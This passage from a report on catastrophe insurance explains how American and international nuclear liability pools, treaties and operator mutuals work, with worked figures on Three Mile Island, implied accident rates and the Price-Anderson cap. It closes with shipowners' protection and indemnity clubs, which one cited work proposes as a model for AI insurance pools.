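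Inspections cover what the operator can change. According to *Engineering for Safety* by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool's engineers visit plants, recommend ways to make losses less likely or less severe, and collect information for pricing. ANI uses these inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium.

The inspections also cover workers' routine exposure to radiation. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pool had begun to see claims over this exposure as a more realistic source of losses than a meltdown. This was sensible for an insurer, but it meant that some of the inspection effort went into frequent, modest claims rather than the rare catastrophe for which Congress had wanted the insurance.

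Trout cites research by John Gudgel that found that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index compiled by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. The correlation is some evidence that insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which they must be able to do if premiums are to reward safety. INPO's index is normally private, so the insurers were probably not just copying published scores.

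The three measures are not fully independent, so some of their agreement may come from shared information. ANI takes a plant's regulatory record into account when it sets premiums, and ANI's engineers stay in contact with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating work. A correlation also does not show that surcharges made any plant safer. A 20% surcharge on the average site premium would cost $300,000 a year, which might get a manager's attention but would rarely pay for a major repair.

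Gudgel's 2022 dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, compares nuclear power with pollution and health-care cybersecurity. It concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms using emerging technologies, not that it usually does.

### What Three Mile Island cost

The system's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pools then had $140 million of cover available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers were ready to pay for their evacuation. Adjusters advanced families money for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. The families returned several thousand dollars. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

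Lawsuits took much longer, and the last ended only in 2003. The pools paid to settle a class action over local residents' economic losses. In total they spent about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses. Legal costs count against the policy limit, so in a larger accident they would leave less of ANI's layer for victims.

The payments used about half of the available insurance, and neither this accident nor any since has triggered the levy. Three Mile Island showed that the pool could pay evacuees quickly, but it did not test whether the owners of almost a hundred reactors could collect billions of dollars from one another. The accident caused no detectable health effects among workers or the public. At Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami damaged several reactors in 2011, losses exceeded $200 billion, more than twelve times what the American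 system could raise today. Many of those losses might not become legal claims in the United States, but even a fraction of them could exhaust the fund.

The damage inside the plant cost far more than the public's claims. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost about $973 million. Liability insurance doesn't cover that work, so after the accident the NRC began requiring operators to carry property insurance. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

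### Whether insurers predicted meltdowns better than the government

Trout offers nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare catastrophes. He cites *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), whose analysis of premiums suggested that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated a rate 50 times lower, one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout argues that the insurers' implied estimate turned out to be more accurate.

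A premium can be used to infer the accident rate that insurers expect. A single-reactor site currently pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the entire premium paid for expected losses, and each serious accident used up the whole policy, the insurers would break even at one accident in about 455 reactor-years. But premiums also pay for expenses and profit, and insurers charge extra for risks they can't estimate, in case they have underestimated them. The calculation treats these charges as expected losses, which inflates the implied accident rate.

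The pool's refund plan gives some idea of how large the extra charge was. ANI holds about three-quarters of each premium in reserve for ten years, then returns part of it if the industry's claims have been low. It adopted this plan because it lacked enough loss data to set premiums in the ordinary way. Policyholders paid about $27.5 million in liability premiums for 1981, and ANI later returned $13.6 million, or just under half. About a quarter had gone to expenses, taxes, commissions and profit.

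If the one-in-400 figure treats the full liability premium as expected loss, removing the half that ANI returned would lower it to about one in 800. Also removing the quarter for expenses and profit would lower it to one in 1,600, still more than 12 times the Rasmussen rate. This correction is rough. The refund was large partly because no second meltdown happened in the 1980s, which the insurers could not have known in 1981. Some of the returned money was a charge for uncertainty and some was a reasonable provision for an accident that didn't occur, but nobody can now say how large each part was.

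Two other corrections work in opposite directions. Premiums also covered claims unrelated to meltdowns. Three Mile Island accounted for only 14% of the roughly $522 million that ANI paid in claims and expenses up to 2018, so the share of the premium meant for meltdowns may have been small. But Three Mile Island used only half of the available cover. If that were typical of serious accidents, the same premium would imply twice as many of them.

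Hindsight probably explains little of the gap, although the Rasmussen Report came out before Three Mile Island and the 1981 study after it. The whole industry already paid $19.2 million in liability premiums in 1978, when the policy limit was $140 million, and the limit had risen to $160 million by 1981. Relative to the limit, premiums before the accident were therefore about 80% of their 1981 level, which on the same method would imply one accident in roughly 500 reactor-years.

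Trout's evidence that insurers were more accurate is a 1992 NRC study that used records of actual accidents to estimate how often reactor cores suffer damage. With so few accidents, such records can show that an estimate is far too low, but they can't easily confirm a particular alternative. For example, the chance of at least one meltdown in a fleet's first 500 reactor-years is about 2.5% if the true rate is one in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 71% if it is one in 400. One meltdown in that time would be strong evidence against the lower rate. But the chance is about 22% at one in 2,000, so the meltdown would also be quite compatible with a rate five times lower than the insurers' one in 400.

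The insurers' figure fits the years since 1979 less well. About 100 American reactors have operated for 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, so a rate of one in 400 would have produced about 11 serious accidents. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Plants became safer after that accident, so the later record doesn't prove that the 1981 estimate was wrong at the time, but insurers couldn't have kept using it as a forecast. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that refers to the whole fleet of 94 reactors, the rate is about one in 19,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's estimate for an earlier generation of plants.

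The insurers deserve credit for not relying on an official estimate that was probably much too optimistic, though this is not the same as predicting meltdowns. They had to price only the part of a loss below their limit, so the premiums are almost no evidence of how likely they thought a $20 billion accident was.

### The mutual and the industry's inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the operators founded INPO in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice, and NEIL in 1980 to insure their own property against damage. NEIL is now the only insurer providing the onsite cover that the NRC requires. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best, NEIL aims to be strong enough to survive two losses at its full limit.

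INPO borrows engineers from utilities, so a plant's inspectors may include staff from companies that run similar plants. It also accredits operators' training, rates plants' performance and pools data on incidents so that plants can learn from each other's mistakes. Operators that INPO rates highly pay lower insurance premiums, according to Trout and colleagues. NEIL can therefore reward safety without duplicating INPO's technical work.

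Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at any plant would threaten every nuclear company, because the public and Congress might turn against nuclear power as a whole. The levy and the mutual add a direct financial risk. A company with ten reactors could owe up to about $1.66 billion, including the surcharge, for an accident at a competitor's plant, and it would also share in NEIL's losses. It therefore has good reason to want its competitors inspected properly and to let its own engineers help with the inspections.

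These connections also concentrate risk. NEIL reinsures part of ANI's liability policies, and ANI's members reinsure part of NEIL's property cover, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. After a severe accident, NEIL would have to pay for both the damaged plant and part of the public's claims, while the operators that own NEIL would also have to pay the levy. The operators therefore still bear much of the risk, even though insurers contribute money to the system.

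American plants have become safer since these institutions began work. NEI, the industry's trade association, claims in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over 20 years, and that risk in NRC models fell by a factor of three to seven. Trout and colleagues credit INPO, backed by NEIL, with a sharp fall in serious incidents, and note that the insurers have kept more of the risk instead of reinsuring it.

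It is hard to tell how much of this was due to insurance. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and it can close a plant, which costs the operator far more than a higher premium. Operators also earn more when their reactors run without interruption. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) describes American nuclear insurance as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. Because they acted together, there is no comparable American fleet that operated without insurers.

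The growth in retention is not clear evidence of safety either. ANI's members kept 31.1% of the liability risk in 1998 and 66% in 2019, while membership fell from 58 companies to 23 as larger insurers took bigger shares. Arceneaux and colleagues say these insurers had become more comfortable with the risk. Greater safety may be part of the reason, but bigger companies can also bear larger shares of the same risk.

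### The liability cap as a subsidy

Critics argue that the cap is a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it, and that it makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Environmental groups, consumer groups and free-market advocates support this objection. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the American free-market institute AIER, proposes leaving insurance and safety to the market and keeping the government neutral between nuclear power and other energy sources.

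Economists disagree about the subsidy's size. Heyes and Heyes estimated in 1998 that it was worth $2.3 million per reactor per year, or about $237 million for the industry. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at $600,000 per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

Small differences in the assumed chance of disaster can produce a gap of this size. If a severe accident caused $200 billion in claims, about $184 billion of that would exceed today's cap. The expected cost of that excess is $600,000 per reactor per year if such an accident happens once in about 306,000 reactor-years, and $2.3 million if it happens once in 80,000. No accident record is long enough for anyone to tell which rate is more accurate.

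Defenders reply that the system has cost the public almost nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues note that the federal government has had no indemnity obligation for large operating reactors since 1982. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, credits the Act with giving companies and the public certainty for more than 65 years. The low cost so far is a weak argument, because a guarantee has value even in years when nobody uses it. The government also promises up to $500 million for reactors too small to join the levy.

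A better defence of the Act is that bankruptcy would cap what operators pay even without it. Suppose an accident causes $20 billion in claims and the operator is worth $10 billion. Under ordinary liability law, the victims would get the operator's $10 billion plus whatever insurance it had chosen to buy, while the Act would provide about $16.3 billion. Any company that could owe more than it can pay therefore enjoys some of the subsidy that critics attribute to the Act. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1978 when it called the fund a reasonable substitute for suing a utility that might run out of money.

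This justifies the levy better than it justifies the cap. Congress could keep the levy and still let victims pursue the operator for the remaining $3.7 billion. Insurers object that economic channelling depends on the cap, because suppliers who feared claims above the fund would want their own policies and use up capacity that now goes to operators. A law barring claims against suppliers would largely meet that objection, so the cap is as much a political choice as an insurance requirement.

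Congress has left little opportunity to revisit that choice. In 2021 the NRC recommended renewing the Act for ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports. In 2024 Congress instead extended it to the end of 2065.

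## How national nuclear pools reinsure one another

The American levy works because many companies own reactors there. Most countries have far fewer reactors and owners, so their insurers look abroad for extra money. British insurers formed a pool in 1956 to gather enough capacity to cover a serious accident, and insurers in other countries copied the design, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, says the pools now reinsure one another through a system that includes 28 countries.

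### One route for nuclear risk

The system depends on insurers excluding radioactive contamination from their ordinary policies. Mapfre's *Consortia for Nuclear Insurance* (2004), written by the general manager of Spain's pool, recounts that insurers took legal advice in the late 1950s and learned that their existing policies would pay for most damage from contamination. Because of this silent cover, one release could have produced claims up to the full limit on every house, factory and liability policy in the affected area. Insurers therefore introduced the exclusion, even in countries that had no reactors and no pool.

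Insurers then offered the excluded cover again through a single pool in each country. Each member commits a fixed sum for its own account, meaning it may not reinsure its share separately. The pool insures the local reactor operator, keeps as much of the risk as its members can bear, and offers the rest to pools abroad. Those pools divide what they accept among their members and send shares of their local risks in return.

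For example, a pool might insure a reactor for €500 million, keep €200 million and pass €50 million to each of six foreign pools. If one of those foreign pools has 20 equal members, each member can lose at most €2.5 million on that reactor.

The ban on private reinsurance stops an insurer from taking the same risk twice without knowing it. Suppose a large German reinsurer commits €20 million to the German pool for one reactor. Three French insurers each commit €10 million to the same reactor through the French pool, and each privately reinsures half its share with the German reinsurer. An accident would then cost the reinsurer €35 million, although it had decided to risk only €20 million. The pools' rules require the French insurers to keep their shares, so the reinsurer can lose at most €20 million through the pools.

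The exclusion prevents the other form of double counting. Without it, the same reinsurer might also owe money on thousands of home and business policies near the reactor, with no practical way to add up those amounts in advance. Mapfre considers it impossible to control the accumulated exposure unless insurers exclude nuclear risks from all the relevant policies. A standard clause called NMA 1975 similarly excludes nuclear power stations from ordinary reinsurance contracts.

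The boundary between the pools and the ordinary market has to be exact, because one accident can involve both a conventional fire and contamination. The pools will insure a plant's nuclear and non-nuclear risks only together. Ordinary insurers cover a power station during construction, and a pool may take over in stages, covering the fuel store when the fuel arrives and the rest of the station when the reactor starts up. Some pools also let suppliers buy back the cover that the nuclear exclusion removed from their policies.

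### What the pools gain by exchanging risks

When pools take shares of one another's policies, each pool's losses become smaller but more frequent. Suppose ten pools each insure one reactor for €500 million, and each reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the policy. A pool that kept its whole policy would lose €500 million about once in 1,000 years. If every pool instead took a tenth of each policy, each would lose €50 million about once in 100 years. The expected loss is €500,000 a year either way, but the standard deviation of the annual loss falls from about €15.8 million to €5 million. The exchange would not reduce this variation if one cause damaged all ten reactors in the same year.

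The pools run the exchange with little administration. They deal with one another without brokers, under common rules that any two pools can vary by agreement. Each pool sends its partners a document that sets out its members, their percentage shares, the security behind their promises and its policy wording, with an English translation. According to Mapfre, members pay about 7.5% towards expenses instead of a reinsurance commission.

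Mapfre also describes the reinsurance as the joint liability of the members, which suggests that the others would have to pay if one failed, unlike in the American pool. A pool that buys reinsurance from a foreign pool therefore needs to know how that pool is organised as well as how much cover it offers.

Most exchanges are facultative, which means that a pool decides on each risk separately and can decline a particular plant or take a smaller share of it. American Nuclear Insurers reinsures foreign pools this way except in Japan, where it takes liability business under a quota share treaty that gives it less choice. It also reinsures EMANI, the European nuclear operators' mutual, for property losses above a threshold. The American pool tells prospective members that its foreign business usually contributes substantially to its results.

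It is less clear how much help the American pool receives from abroad. The World Nuclear Association states that about half of the pool's liability capacity comes from foreign sources such as Lloyd's, but it describes a pool with some 60 members. The pool that Arceneaux and colleagues described in 2019 was much smaller and passed only 6.9% of its risk to reinsurers worldwide. The Association's figure is probably old, or includes capacity from foreign-owned members.

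### Who supplies the capacity

The most detailed comparison of the pools' sizes dates from 2010. Insurance Day's *Insurance Pools*, which took its figures from the French pool, put the combined capacity of the ten largest at €3.668 billion for liability and property damage together.

| Pool | Capacity in 2010 (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Japan | 728 |
| Switzerland | 612 |
| France | 522 |
| United Kingdom | 516 |
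| Germany | 498 |
| China | 331 |
| Sweden and Finland | 181 |
| United States | 106 |
| Belgium | 96 |
| Spain | 78 |

The top five pools supplied 78% of the total. Switzerland had only five reactors but the second-largest pool, because capacity depends on how much money a country's insurers and reinsurers have and want to commit. The American figure looks too small, since American Nuclear Insurers was selling domestic policies of about $375 million around that time. The table may therefore show only what each pool would offer for a foreign plant.

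Mapfre's figure for 2004 was about €1.2 billion for property and liability together. Mapfre may have meant the most that the system would cover at one plant, while Insurance Day added up the pools' capacities, so the difference does not prove that capacity tripled in six years. Among individual pools, India's began in 2015 with a capacity of 15 billion rupees, and the American pool raised its limit to $500 million per site in 2024.

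No very large loss has yet tested whether the pools would pay one another promptly. IEA's *Insurance of Nuclear Risks* (2013), a set of slides on how the pools operate, lists four accidents under liability claims. Private insurers did not cover the losses from Chernobyl or Fukushima. The claims from Three Mile Island were well within the American pool's limit. After the 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura, Japan, insurance paid ¥1 billion and the plant's parent company paid the other ¥13.5 billion, according to the World Nuclear Association.

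### The law that makes a foreign reactor insurable

An insurer in Zurich can assess a share of a French reactor's risk only if it knows who may sue, in which court and for how much. Treaties settle most of these questions. According to Froggatt and Carroll (2010), governments wanted the original agreements to remove legal and financial uncertainty so that a young industry could grow, and to provide clear procedures and some compensation for victims.

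| Agreement | What it does |
|---|---|
| Paris Convention (1960) | Sets liability rules for most of Western Europe |
| Brussels Supplementary Convention (1963) | Adds public money from the country of the accident, then from all the parties together |
| Vienna Convention (1963) | Sets similar rules for countries mostly outside Western Europe |
| Joint Protocol (1988) | Lets victims in Vienna countries claim for accidents in Paris countries, and the reverse |
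| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (1997) | Adds an international fund, and is open to countries outside Paris and Vienna |

Under these agreements the operator is strictly liable and is the only party victims can sue. Lawyers call this legal channelling, and it goes further than American economic channelling, which leaves suppliers open to lawsuits. The operator must hold insurance or other security. Only courts in the country of the accident can hear claims, and they must not treat foreign victims worse than local ones.

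Most countries also limit the amount of claims and the time for making them. The 1960 Paris Convention capped an operator's liability at 15 million of the International Monetary Fund's Special Drawing Rights, about $21 million at 2026 rates. The original Paris and Vienna conventions generally required victims to sue within ten years. A pool that took 10% of a reactor's cover could therefore calculate the most it might owe and roughly when it would stop facing new claims.

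A revision of the Paris and Brussels conventions, signed in 2004, came into force only in January 2022. It raised the operator's share to €700 million, and added €500 million from the country where the accident happens and €300 million from the member countries jointly. If an accident in France caused €2 billion of damage, those three sources would pay €1.5 billion and leave €500 million uncovered. The revision also dropped the requirement to cap liability, so countries that prefer unlimited liability could join.

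The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives the present amounts for power reactors:

| Country | Operator's liability | Insurance or other security required |
|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| United Kingdom | €1.1 billion in 2026, rising to €1.2 billion in 2027 | The same |
| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion |
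| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion |

Unlimited liability helps victims only as far as the operator can pay. By late 2025, people evacuated because of the Fukushima accident had received more than ¥11 trillion, over 90 times the security that Japanese law requires. No pool could have covered most of that, and the payments went through a body that the government set up and helped to finance. In Germany, insurance supplies only about €256 million of the €2.5 billion in required security, and much of the rest depends on the nuclear companies.

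National laws still require different amounts of liability cover, which can complicate a single journey across borders. According to Mapfre, a lorry carrying nuclear fuel from Spain to Sweden in 2004 needed cover of €6 million in Spain, €23 million in France and €297 million in Belgium.

Many reactors are also outside the older treaties. In April 2026 the Paris rules applied to about 92 operating reactors and the Vienna rules to about 78. China belongs to none of the conventions, but its insurers are active in the pooling system. Chinese law contains most of the conventions' principles, and the pools can accept a suitable national law in place of a treaty.

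### Inspections, conditions and refusals

The IEA slides list what the pools require before they will cover a country's reactors. The country must belong to a convention or have acceptable liability law of its own. The pools also require a technically acceptable plant and an adequate regulator. Local insurers should take part and be free to buy reinsurance abroad, and the operator must be able to pay premiums in hard currency. Much of this list concerns whether the pools can rely on the courts and collect their money, rather than whether the reactor is safe.

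The pools assess plants using insurance surveys and information from reactors around the world. They have published joint guidelines on preventing machinery breakdown (2000), protecting plants from fire (2006), and nuclear safety and operations (2010). Mapfre describes close collaboration on technical assessment, although each pool sets its own requirements. A pool can offer less cover for a plant it judges to be weaker, which Mapfre states can reduce the available capacity substantially.

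There is little evidence that any of this changed how operators run their plants. A survey can lead to a useful recommendation, and a shortage of cover gives an operator a reason to follow it. But neither Mapfre's article nor the IEA slides name a plant that made an improvement to get more insurance, or compare surveyed plants with others. Mapfre's article comes from the head of a pool, who would have had good reason to mention a success.

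Soviet-designed reactors would be a good test of how pools decide whom to reinsure, since Western governments and insurers had doubts about these reactors after Chernobyl. The known dates suggest that law and institutions mattered a great deal in those decisions. Russia's pool has insured reactor operators since 1998, but at first it exchanged reinsurance only with Ukraine and China. The World Nuclear Association reports that the Chinese arrangement "was seen as more symbolic than substantial". Russia became a party to the Vienna Convention in 2005, and its pool joined the international system in 2009. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine all have Soviet-designed reactors, and their pools appear on the list of pools that Insurance Day published around 2011.

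The order of events in Russia fits the pools' requirement for suitable law, but it does not show that insurers caused the change. Governments have other reasons to join these treaties. When Japan decided to join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2013, its foreign minister said the aim was to make it easier for foreign companies to help at Fukushima. The order of events also does not show whether any Soviet-designed reactor became safer because a pool demanded it.

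India's case is better documented, and it also gives little support to the idea that insurers spread common rules by refusing cover. Its 2010 liability law let an operator recover money from suppliers after an accident, contrary to the conventions. In 2015 the state reinsurer GIC Re announced a pool of 11 domestic insurers with 15 billion rupees of capacity, equal to the operator's liability limit. The British pool helped to set it up but did not join. The new pool planned to insure suppliers as well as operators, so companies could insure against the unusual rule while it stayed in force.

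India ratified the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2016 but kept the supplier clause until December 2025, when a new law removed it. The Indian pool was ten years old by then, so if foreign pools had wanted the clause removed, any influence they had was slow.

It is also unclear how much Indian operators must now insure. The World Nuclear Association reports that the 2025 law sets limits by reactor size, up to 30 billion rupees for the largest. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's table still lists 15 billion, in an entry last updated in January 2026. The agency calls the table unofficial and does not guarantee it, so the entry may not yet reflect the new law. If the higher limit applies, the pool's original capacity would cover half of it.

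In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident, Japan's pool announced that it would not renew the plant owner Tepco's policy, which was due to expire the following January. The law still required Tepco to have ¥120 billion of security. Tepco looked for cover from other private insurers, but in January 2012 it deposited the full amount with a government office instead.

A pool's refusal to insure therefore has less force where an operator can legally replace insurance with cash or a state guarantee. The refusal forced Tepco to find a great deal of money, but it came too late to prevent the disaster. The pools would have had more influence if they had threatened beforehand to withdraw cover over a particular weakness, such as poor flood protection.

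### Damage the pools would not cover

The original conventions covered death, injury and damage to property. The revised versions expanded what insurers were asked to cover by adding economic loss, the cost of restoring a damaged environment, lost income from using or enjoying the environment, and the cost of preventive measures. They also let people claim for bodily injury for up to 30 years.

Insurers objected to parts of this. The IEA slides separate the kinds of damage that pools can insure from those that are difficult to insure, and set the dividing line for claim periods at ten years. World Nuclear News' *Study examines nuclear liability insurance market* reports that the wider cover seemed to be at the limits of what can be insured.

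A 30-year period is difficult for insurers because they would have to keep money available for claims long after they had collected the premiums for that cover. Some cancers take decades to appear, and the same cancers occur without radiation exposure. Someone who falls ill 25 years after a release may have a good claim, but a pool cannot easily estimate in advance how many such people there will be. The pool's members may also have changed several times by then.

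Environmental damage is hard to price for other reasons. If contamination closes a public beach, a hotel may be able to show that it lost €200,000 of bookings. It is much harder to say how clean the beach must be before restoration is complete, or how much the restoration will cost in the end. The cost of preventive measures depends partly on how many people officials decide to evacuate, and for how long.

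The World Nuclear Association blames such decisions for much of the cost of Fukushima, arguing that the government kept people away from areas where exposure would have been low. The association represents the industry and so has an interest in that view, and a government may reasonably prefer to be cautious after a meltdown. But the example shows why insurers worry about this kind of claim, since a change in evacuation policy could multiply the loss without any further release of radiation.

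Governments chose to make operators liable for these losses and to fill gaps in the insurance where necessary, rather than exclude the losses from the conventions and leave victims without compensation for them. In the United Kingdom, the law allows the government to provide insurance or an indemnity when operators cannot buy cover privately. INDECS's *Preliminary Report for DECC* (2011), written for the British energy department, examined whether the state would have to insure the new liabilities. It described reinsurance as possibly the best method, because private insurers could keep issuing the policies while the state took the part of the risk they did not want.

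INDECS also recommended that the government charge a premium that reflected the risk and was high enough to attract private insurers as soon as possible. If the premium were too low, private insurers couldn't compete, and the government's temporary support would become permanent.

In Switzerland, the problem was the amount of cover available rather than the kinds of damage covered. Early in 2015 the country changed its law so that the state would cover losses between 500 million and 1 billion Swiss francs, for a premium. According to the World Nuclear Association, it did so because the international pool could not provide the required cover. Switzerland had the second-largest pool in 2010, which suggests that even a well-funded national pool could not keep up with rising legal requirements.

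Insurers have suggested that they could provide an extra $10 billion to $15 billion of cover for catastrophes alone, at a price of 0.1 to 0.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the World Nuclear Association. A reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay $8 million to $16 million. For $10 billion of cover, those premiums would match losses if an accident used up the whole sum once every 625 to 1,250 reactor-years. Large nuclear accidents have been much rarer, so the price must include a large charge for uncertainty and for the capital at risk.

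At that higher premium the insurers would cover a larger sum, but they would keep their main exclusions. They would pay only after an event above a defined level of severity, would want a narrower definition of nuclear damage, and would not accept claims for bodily injury over 30 years.

### The complaint about competition and the operators' mutuals

Reinsurance between national pools also gives operators little choice. An operator that dislikes its local pool's price cannot easily turn to a foreign pool, because the foreign pool probably reinsures the local one already. According to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, a chapter of the European Commission's 2020 study of nuclear third-party liability insurance, operators saw little real competition among the pools and founded mutuals in the 1970s as an alternative.

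The first mutual was an American one, the forerunner of NEIL, formed in 1973. European operators formed EMANI in 1978 to insure plants against physical damage. It now has about 55 members and covers about 100 sites. In 2002 they created ELINI to cover liability. The European Commission describes the market as two competing blocks, the pools and the mutuals. It found that NEIL had largely displaced the American pool from property insurance by 2010, but that mutuals were less important in liability.

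Mutuals are better suited to property insurance than to liability insurance. Operators know what their plants are worth and how likely their equipment is to fail, and they choose how much property cover to buy. Liability insurance involves claims from thousands of strangers and a legal duty to hold financial security, so a large group of outside insurers is more useful there.

The blocks are also less separate than described, since American Nuclear Insurers reinsures EMANI and exchanges risks with NEIL. An operator can still get a lower price from a mutual, but some of the money to pay the mutual's claims may come from competing insurers.

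In the pools' defence, Mapfre claims that nuclear companies pay rates as good as or better than those in other industries, because the pools add only a tiny percentage for expenses. But a pool with low expenses and few rivals can still charge too much for the risk itself. The pools' best defence is that each insurer can risk only a limited amount of money on one reactor. If three rival pools formed in one country, they might have to approach the same foreign insurers, and total capacity would not triple.

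The European Commission's *Increasing NTPL Capacity for the Future* reports that most current providers could offer more capacity immediately, and that many insurers could supply more than the law requires. It describes the market as generally driven by demand. Operators have little reason to buy more than the legal minimum, so their policies do not reflect the unused capacity. These statements rest partly on what insurers told the researchers, and insurers may promise more in a survey than they would commit in a contract.

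World Nuclear News draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same study, reporting that compensation after a major accident would be limited because insurers lack the capacity to cover all the liabilities operators must secure. Both accounts can be right, because insurers may have spare money for injuries and property damage within ten years of an accident but refuse to use any of it to cover environmental claims or illnesses that appear 25 years later.

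A legal requirement to buy more insurance would therefore probably bring in more money for losses that the pools already understand, but governments would still have to pay for other losses or leave victims without cover. New insurers have shown little interest in either kind of business. The European Commission found little new capacity in the decade before its study, even though the nuclear industry's common safety reviews should make it easier for operators to insure one another.

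## Shipowners' liability clubs and ship classification

Shipowners cover what they may owe other people through mutuals known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, whereas nuclear operators use mutuals mostly to insure their own plants. A club pays when a ship injures a sailor or passenger, pollutes a coast, damages cargo or leaves a wreck that the owner must remove. Owners insure the ship itself separately.

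Shipowners' liability clubs originated in the 1850s and provide cover at cost (Bardot, 2011, *Overview of the Group and Club system*). They have shared large claims with one another since 1899 (International Group of P&I Clubs, 2016, *Annual Review 2015/2016*). The International Group now has twelve clubs, which cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club. In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes AI pools modelled on these clubs.

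### How the clubs would pay a $1 billion claim

The UK P&I Club (2025) sets out the Group's arrangements for the 2026/27 policy year. Each club pays the first $10 million of any claim against a ship it insures, and all twelve share the next $90 million. Above $100 million, the clubs jointly buy reinsurance up to $3.35 billion. If a claim exceeded that, they would ask their members for more money, which is called an overspill call.

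The Swedish Club's *Protection & Indemnity Insurance 2026/2027 Part 2* (2025) explains how the clubs divide the shared $90 million. Up to $50 million, each club's share depends on its tonnage, premiums and claims record. From $50 million to $100 million, the club with the claim pays 7.5% and all the clubs divide the rest by tonnage. A club whose ships produce more claims therefore pays somewhat more than other clubs, even in the shared layers.

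Suppose a fire on a container ship leads to $1 billion in claims for lost cargo, injuries and removal of the wreck.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The ship's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $50 million | All twelve clubs, by formula | $40 million |
| $50 million to $100 million | The ship's own club | $3.75 million |
| | All twelve clubs, by tonnage | $46.25 million |
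| $100 million to $750 million | Hydra, the clubs' captive | $103.6 million |
| | Outside reinsurers | $546.4 million |
| $750 million to $1 billion | Outside reinsurers | $250 million |

Hydra is a Bermuda company in which each club has a separate account, so one club's losses can't reduce another's funds. According to the International Group of P&I Clubs, it lets the clubs keep premiums they would otherwise pay to commercial reinsurers. In 2026/27 Hydra pays the first $103.6 million of the year's losses in the part of the lowest reinsurance layer that the clubs place on the open market. The table assumes no earlier accident has used up that sum.

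Outside reinsurers would pay about $796 million of the total and the clubs about $204 million. A club responsible for a tenth of every shared layer would pay about $33 million if it had insured the ship, and about $19 million if another club had.

The $1 billion claim would not lead to a call on shipowners, but a $5 billion claim would exceed the reinsurance by $1.65 billion. For each ship, the owner would then owe at most 2.5% of the limit that a 1976 treaty sets on the owner's liability for property damage. If that limit were $20 million, the owner would pay up to $500,000 for someone else's accident. The clubs do not collect any of this money in advance. Before the latest increase in reinsurance, the American Club estimated that these payments would bring the total available for one claim to about $8 billion.

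Oil pollution is an exception because the clubs cap cover for it at $1 billion. A spill as costly as the container fire would exhaust that cover, and the clubs would not call on members for more.

Reinsurers have also restricted cover for losses that could affect many ships at once. Since 2022 they have set an annual limit on what they pay towards the part of any claim above $750 million that arises from malicious cyberattacks or pandemics. The limit is now $1.6 billion for each risk, and the clubs share any shortfall. Reinsurers exclude war risks in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian waters from the clubs' main war cover, and the Group could buy only $125 million of separate cover for them. An AI pool would probably face similar limits, since it would insure only risks of this kind.

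### What an owner must do to stay covered

Premiums give a shipowner little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The Swedish Club counts at most $3 million of any claim in an owner's loss record and spreads the cost of larger claims over all its members. The owner of the burnt container ship would have the same record as an owner whose accident cost $3 million. The club considers it too burdensome for one member to carry more. That is reasonable for a mutual, but it means other rules have to provide most of the incentive to take care.

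The main one is that a ship must stay "in class". Classification societies are private bodies that set technical standards for ships, survey them and certify those that comply. Insurers of ships' hulls founded them for this purpose. The London P&I Club's *Class 5 The Protecting and Indemnity (P&I) Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* require owners to:

- keep the ship in class with a society that the club approves, and give 30 days' notice before changing society
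- tell the society promptly about damage that might need repair
- carry out the society's recommendations on time
- comply with the safety rules of the ship's flag state, the country that registers it
- let the club read the society's records and send its own inspector.

If an owner breaks any of these rules, the club pays nothing for liabilities that arise during the breach, even if the breach did not cause them, unless a committee of members decides otherwise. Under this wording, an owner who missed a deadline for repairing a hatch cover could lose cover for an unrelated collision.

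The Swedish Club is stricter about class. Its cover ends without notice as soon as a ship loses class. But if an owner breaches the International Safety Management Code, the club may reject claims only for losses that the breach caused. The Code has applied to passenger ships, tankers, gas carriers and bulk carriers since 1998, and to other cargo ships since 2002. It requires shipping companies to run a documented safety system, so cover depends on how a company is managed as well as on the condition of its ships.

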